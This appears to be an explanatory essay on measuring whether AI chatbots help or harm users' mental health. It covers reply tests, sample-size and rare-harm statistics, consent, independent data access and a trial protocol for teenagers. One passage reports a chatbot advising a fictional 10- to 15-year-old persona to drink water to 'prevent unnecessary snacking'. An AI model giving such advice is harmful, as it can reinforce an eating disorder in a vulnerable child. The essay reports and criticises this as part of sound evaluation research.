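The clinicians agreed on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. If each approved of half the replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each approved of 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa at most 0.28. Experts disagree often enough that a gap of a few points between two models may depend on who graded them. Diel and colleagues add that early independent analyses still found risks after the update.

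Developers now publish such tests in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for users under 18, covering sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra scored higher than its predecessor in all six areas. The card warns that these tests, too, use unusually hard cases and don't show how often teenagers get bad replies.

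Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September 2026, shows how much a score depends on the set-up. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), 99.3% of the model's replies to single messages about suicide or self-harm were harmless. In longer conversations, with another Claude model playing the user, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60%. That figure rose to 94% with the system prompt from Anthropic's app.

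A company that builds a companion app on the same model could get results closer to 60% if it writes poor instructions, so an evaluation should test the finished product. The 60% also has a margin of error of 14 points, which implies a sample of about 50 conversations if it is an ordinary 95% margin. That sample is too small to distinguish the 60% from the 54% that an earlier model scored.

A test's name can also mislead. Fable 5.1 scored 100% in the app on long "child safety" conversations, but the examples Anthropic discusses are mostly about people who might abuse or exploit children. The app is only for adults, so the score provides little evidence about how a lonely 14-year-old would fare with the app.

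Outside researchers also use simulated users. The audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues scored nine chatbots on 13 kinds of mental health risk, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, scripted questions about weight, eating or appearance for ten fictional 10- to 15-year-olds. The chatbots told them to talk to trusted adults and professionals, but one also suggested drinking water to "prevent unnecessary snacking". That advice is harmless for most children but may be risky for a girl hiding an eating disorder.

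### Do better replies lead to better lives?

Using reply scores as evidence of wellbeing assumes that people who get better replies end up better off. This is plausible, but a similar assumption failed in medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths, even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

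Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that the assumption can fail for chatbots too. Colder versions of a chatbot left people less interested in AI companionship than warmer ones did, which many graders would count as an improvement, but after a month people's emotional health was the same with both.

Few studies have tested the assumption. *Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Gong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 132 studies and lists "weak links" between automated scores and users' wellbeing among the field's problems. Of the 126 studies that used questionnaires or scales, 87 had fewer than 100 participants and only four had more than 1,000. None of the studies included children under 11, and the review excluded research on people with severe mental illness.

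Some grading rules also rest on unsettled clinical questions. Anthropic counts it as progress that its model less often suggests substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes, because clinicians dispute these methods and research hasn't shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. But neither reason shows that users are safer without these suggestions, and only a study of people who self-harm could settle that question.

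Reply tests are still worth running because they are cheap and fast, and they can catch a dangerous model before anyone uses it. Nobody needs a trial to decide that an assistant shouldn't explain suicide methods to a person in crisis. A trial is necessary when a company claims that its assistant is good for people, or that a safeguard has made them better off.

### State the claim and the comparison

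The claim "Our assistant supports wellbeing" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the product, the users, the outcome, the period and the alternative the product is compared with. An example is "Over six months, people over 70 who live alone and use the assistant's voice mode become less lonely than similar people who receive a weekly phone call from a volunteer".

The study must examine the kind of use the claim describes. Diel and colleagues point out that most reviews of mental health chatbots cover supervised use or specialised tools, whereas much of the observed harm comes from people using general assistants on their own. A study supporting a claim about everyday use therefore needs participants who can chat unsupervised, at night, and for as long as they like.

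The comparison must suit whoever will use the answer. If a study shows only that the new version is better than the old one, a parent can't use it to decide whether to allow the assistant at all, and the company shouldn't advertise it as if a parent could.

### Choose two sources for each construct

No single source measures every construct well, so the evaluator should choose a main source for each construct and a second one to check it. The evaluator should take the result from the main source and use the second to judge how far to trust that result.

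| Construct | Main source | Checking source | What the check can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Log of times and amounts | Evening diary covering every chatbot | Use of other services; shared accounts |
| Mood | Short self-report scale, answered outside the app | Interviewer who doesn't know the user's group | Careless or guarded answers |
| Emotional reliance | Self-report of neglected obligations and failed attempts to cut down | Parent's, partner's or friend's report of missed obligations | Users who want to protect the chatbot |
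| Social life | Diary of meetings and calls | Friend's report | Contact that the user forgets or exaggerates |
| Delusions | Clinician's interview | Relative's dated notes on sleep, speech and behaviour | Changes that the user hides or doesn't recognise |
| Crises | Hospital and death records | Private self-report of self-harm and suicidal thoughts | Crises that never reach a hospital |

These choices suit most adults and teenagers, but someone with severe dementia can't fill in a mood scale, so a carer's observations would have to become the main source. The evaluator should also write down beforehand what a disagreement between the two sources would mean.

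### Recruit enough vulnerable people and keep track of them

If 1% of users have a psychotic disorder, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. An evaluator who wants to know how the assistant affects them must recruit them deliberately. A rough formula for the number needed is

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations)²

An evaluation needs about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,600 per group for a difference of 0.1. If the claim is about vulnerable users, the vulnerable users alone must reach these numbers.

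Small studies are easy to overinterpret. In *Detecting Experiential Differences Between LLM Versions Using Psychometric Scales*, van der Maden, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 39 adults to a nine-minute journaling session with one of two versions of Claude. The newer version scored slightly higher on every scale, but no difference was statistically significant. A study this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. They nonetheless conclude that the scales can detect "subtle but consistent differences". The consistency is weak evidence because the same people filled in all the scales in one sitting, and anyone in a good mood would probably have scored high on several.

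An evaluator studying minors also has to know who is a minor. An age typed into an app isn't enough, and a company's estimate can be wrong. Schools know their pupils' ages and can confirm that a participant is between 13 and 17 without giving the company a name or a birth date. In a study of adults, the evaluator can check each participant's identity document once and keep only the result.

Measurement should start before people first use the assistant, or before they switch to the version under test, and continue at fixed times, including after they stop. A study that ends on the last day of use would miss what happens afterwards. A user who feels less lonely during six months of nightly chats may feel worse than ever when the service closes or she gives it up, while another may feel better after stopping and realise how much sleep she had been losing.

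The evaluator should also follow up with people who drop out, because they may have left when the assistant upset them. They should stay in the group they started in, be offered a two-minute questionnaire, and have their school or health records collected if they agreed to this at the start. Some will still be lost, so the evaluator should calculate how badly they would have to be doing to overturn the result. Suppose a new version appears to improve mood by 0.10 standard deviations, but a quarter of its users cannot be reached. If those users did 0.4 standard deviations worse than the analysis assumed, the average benefit falls by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, to zero.

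Finally, the evaluator should choose one main outcome and settle the analysis plan before seeing any results, and publish it. Six constructs with two sources each produce 12 possible outcomes. If the assistant had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The plan should also specify the version of any grader, since OpenAI warns that its graders and datasets change and that scores from different system cards generally can't be compared.

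### How many people does it take to rule out a rare harm?

A study with no serious harm among its participants can still be compatible with a lot of harm among users. If the true risk for each person is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with no cases is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

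If a study finds no cases of a harm among n participants, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI had 981 participants. Even if none had come to serious harm, the upper bound would have been 3 ÷ 981 ≈ 0.31%, so the trial could not have excluded a risk of 0.3%. Among 800 million weekly users, that risk would mean 2.4 million people. To exclude a risk of 1 in 10,000, a study would need about 30,000 participants and no cases.

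Even 30,000 may be too few. If the study detects only half of the harms, the upper bound doubles and the study needs 60,000 participants to bring it back down. The bound also applies only to the average participant. If 300 of the 30,000 have bipolar disorder and none of them comes to harm, the risk for people like them could still be as high as 1%.

When a harm also happens to people who don't use chatbots, a zero count is unlikely, so the evaluation needs to test whether the harm happens more often with the assistant. If one teenager in 1,000 would go to hospital for self-harm during the study without the assistant, and two in 1,000 would with it, a trial needs about 23,500 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

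Starting from the people who were harmed can be more practical. In a case-control study, researchers could compare the earlier chatbot use of teenagers who went to hospital for self-harm with that of similar teenagers who didn't. If 10% of the second group had used the assistant heavily at night, about 280 teenagers in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of the odds. Such a study is far cheaper than a trial of 47,000 people but gives much weaker evidence of cause, since a teenager in despair may chat at night because she can't sleep. Donated logs would help show whether the late nights came before the despair, unless families of harmed teenagers were much more willing than others to donate them.

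### Plan for danger and consent

Any study that asks vulnerable people about suicide will find some who are in danger. Before it begins, the evaluator must decide which answers trigger a call, who makes it and how quickly, and what happens if nobody picks up. Participants also need to know these procedures.

The safest arrangement is to have a clinician watch every conversation. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a trial in which 100 patients used a Google chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment while doctors watched and could stop the session. The doctors stopped no sessions, but in three they added safety information or corrected a minor error. By the rule of three, the true share of sessions that a doctor would stop could still be as high as about 3%. The trial also tested the chatbot only under a doctor's supervision, which most people at home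 don't have.

A compromise is to let people chat unsupervised and check on them with a short weekly questionnaire. The team should respond to danger in the same way in every group. It should also record each intervention as a crisis, even when it prevented injury. Otherwise an assistant could look safe because the researchers kept stepping in before its users were hurt. An independent board should see the results as they come in and be able to stop the study.

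Consent is harder to get for the people the study most needs. Researchers usually ask for a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, but a teenager who secretly uses a chatbot for comfort won't ask her parents to sign a consent form. Researchers can invite every pupil in a school, whether or not they use AI, so that taking part doesn't reveal who uses it. In some countries, ethics committees can also waive the need for a parent's permission when the risk is low and asking for it would expose the child.

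An adult with a diagnosis may still be able to consent. Researchers should check whether the person understands the study and can weigh up taking part, and check again if their condition changes. Someone with bipolar disorder can decide while well whether researchers may keep collecting their logs during an episode of mania, and whom the researchers should call. If a person can't consent, most countries require a relative or another representative to be involved. Researchers should stop if the person appears unwilling, even if the representative has consented.

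### Who holds the data and who chooses the measures?

In the October 2025 tests, OpenAI defined good behaviour, chose the conversations, ran the grader, recruited the clinicians and published the results. It also consulted outside experts. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces researchers who advise the company on healthy use, and states that the company remains responsible for its decisions. The advisers may greatly improve the tests, but the announcement doesn't give them the right to see the logs or to publish a result that the company dislikes.

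An independent evaluation can still involve the company, because only the company can randomly assign accounts to different versions, and its engineers know what the logs mean. An outside team should choose the main outcome, hold the questionnaires and health records, disclose its funding, and have a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds. Academic authorship isn't enough to establish independence. For example, researchers from Microsoft AI worked on the nine-chatbot audit alongside researchers from universities and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Becker's Behavioral Health.

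Current rules provide only parts of what such a team would need.

- **California's SB 243**, a law of October 2025 on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and to publish it. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rising number could mean more distress, better detection or simply more users. The law doesn't require operators to find out what happened to the people they referred.
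- **The US Federal Trade Commission** ordered seven companies in September 2025, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The commission can demand this without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers go to its staff, though, and it can't publish trade secrets, so outside researchers may never see the underlying data.
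- **The EU's Digital Services Act** lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines in order to study serious risks, including risks to minors and to mental health. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. But this right covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large. Even if it designates a chatbot's search function, researchers may have to argue about whether private conversations are included.

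None of these rules requires a company to measure whether its users are better or worse off. Reiter notes that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents involving medicines and medical devices, but that no comparable duty existed for chatbots when he wrote. He suggests that governments require companies to report safety problems and make it easy for users to report them too. Such reports would help researchers discover new kinds of harm, but they wouldn't show how common a harm is, because some people report and others don't.

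Without a company's cooperation, researchers can still combine donated chats with questionnaires to study how use and mood change together, but they can't assign people to different versions of the assistant.

### Cost, privacy and changing models

Following thousands of people for months is expensive, and a small developer may be unable to afford it, so the requirements should depend on what the developer claims and how many users it has. A start-up with 5,000 adult customers could truthfully say that it has tested its assistant's replies but doesn't know how the product affects wellbeing. A company with millions of teenage users has less excuse for not knowing, particularly if it advertises the product as supportive. Several companies could also share the cost of one panel of participants, using the same questionnaires and clinicians, which would make their results easier to compare.

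The privacy objection is more serious, because a study that combines a distressed teenager's chats, her parents' reports and her hospital record creates a file that could do serious harm if it leaked. Researchers can reduce the risk by collecting less. They need only times and amounts to measure use, and most of the text can stay on the company's servers, where a classifier can process it and send out weekly totals. Someone still has to read a sample of the chats to check the classifier's labels. Participants should consent to that separately, and the study should keep those who refuse.

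Models also change faster than studies finish. Sheen and colleagues ran their scripts on a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT between December 2023 and January 2024, and their paper appeared in December 2025. OpenAI's score on difficult mental health conversations rose from 27% to 92% between versions released seven weeks apart. In a six-month trial that began with the first version, participants would have used the second for most of the trial.

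It is better to test a feature that lasts through several updates, such as a limit on late-night chats, than to freeze the model for the participants. Freezing it would solve this problem, but participants would miss urgent safety fixes, which is worse. In a test of the limit, both groups get every new model, but only one gets the limit. The result is an average over the versions that people used during the study, which are listed in the log.

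If a trial finds that people do better with an assistant that challenges their false beliefs more often, the developer can also use reply tests to check whether the next model still does so. A reply score backed by such a trial is much more trustworthy than the score alone. The link between replies and wellbeing may weaken as models and users change, so the developer should repeat the trial from time to time, and sooner if a new model behaves very differently.

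### A protocol for an assistant used by 13- to 17-year-olds

Suppose a company has revised its assistant for teenagers. The revised version disagrees more readily, winds down long chats after 11 p.m. and more often suggests talking to a friend. To decide whether to keep the changes, the company tests whether, over 26 weeks, the revised version leaves teenagers with raised distress less lonely than the current version does.

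The study uses the current version of the assistant as the comparison because many teenagers without it would use a different one. The study will therefore not show whether they would be better off with no chatbot.

A university team invites all pupils aged 13 to 17 at a range of schools, and the schools confirm their ages. If one teenager in five has a distress score above the chosen threshold, the team must screen about 6,000 to find 1,200 who do. It also recruits 1,200 teenagers with lower scores, in case the revision affects them differently. All 2,400 already use the assistant or want to start.

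| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before recruitment | The team publishes its plan; an independent board sets the rules for stopping early |
| Two weeks before the start | Teenagers answer a private questionnaire; parents answer a separate one |
| Week 0 | A computer assigns half of each distress group to each version |
| Every week | Teenagers answer three questions outside the assistant, one of them about safety |
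| Weeks 1, 13 and 26 | Teenagers keep a diary for seven evenings; parents count late nights and missed activities |
| Week 26 | Teenagers complete the main loneliness scale; interviewers who don't know the groups see all 1,200 distressed teenagers and 120 of the others |
| Week 38 | Everyone answers again, including those who have left the study or stopped using the assistant |

The main outcome is the teenager's own score on a short loneliness scale that doesn't mention chatbots. As a check on that score, teenagers record their time with friends in the diary. Hours of use come from logs, and teenagers also report their use of other chatbots in the diary. For sleep, the team compares parents' counts of late nights with data from wristbands that 600 randomly chosen teenagers wear during the diary weeks. The team predicts that parents will notice earlier nights but not a change in loneliness,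 so the teenagers' loneliness scores wouldn't be undermined if parents reported no change.

If 1% of the weekly answers raise a safety concern, trained staff will make about 24 calls a week. They call the teenager first, on the same day. They tell a parent only if the teenager seems to be in immediate danger, and every participant knows this rule from the start. If telling a parent would put the teenager at risk, staff contact child protection services instead.

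If a quarter of the participants drop out, 450 distressed teenagers would remain in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations but far too few to detect a change in hospital visits for self-harm. To measure those visits, the company introduces the revision in stages to 50,000 other teenagers who have agreed to take part with a parent's permission, half of them chosen at random to get it first. The health service matches them to its records and gives the university only the total for each group. If about one in 1,000 teenagers has such a visit, this part of the study could detect a doubling but would probably miss an increase of a quarter.

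In the plan, the team also states in advance how it will interpret the results. Suppose the distressed teenagers with the revised version end up 0.10 standard deviations less lonely, with a 95% interval from 0.23 less lonely to 0.03 more lonely. The company can't claim that the revision reduces loneliness, because the interval includes zero. It can say that the revision is unlikely to have made these teenagers noticeably lonelier on average. If their wristbands also recorded half an hour more sleep, keeping the late-night limit would be reasonable.
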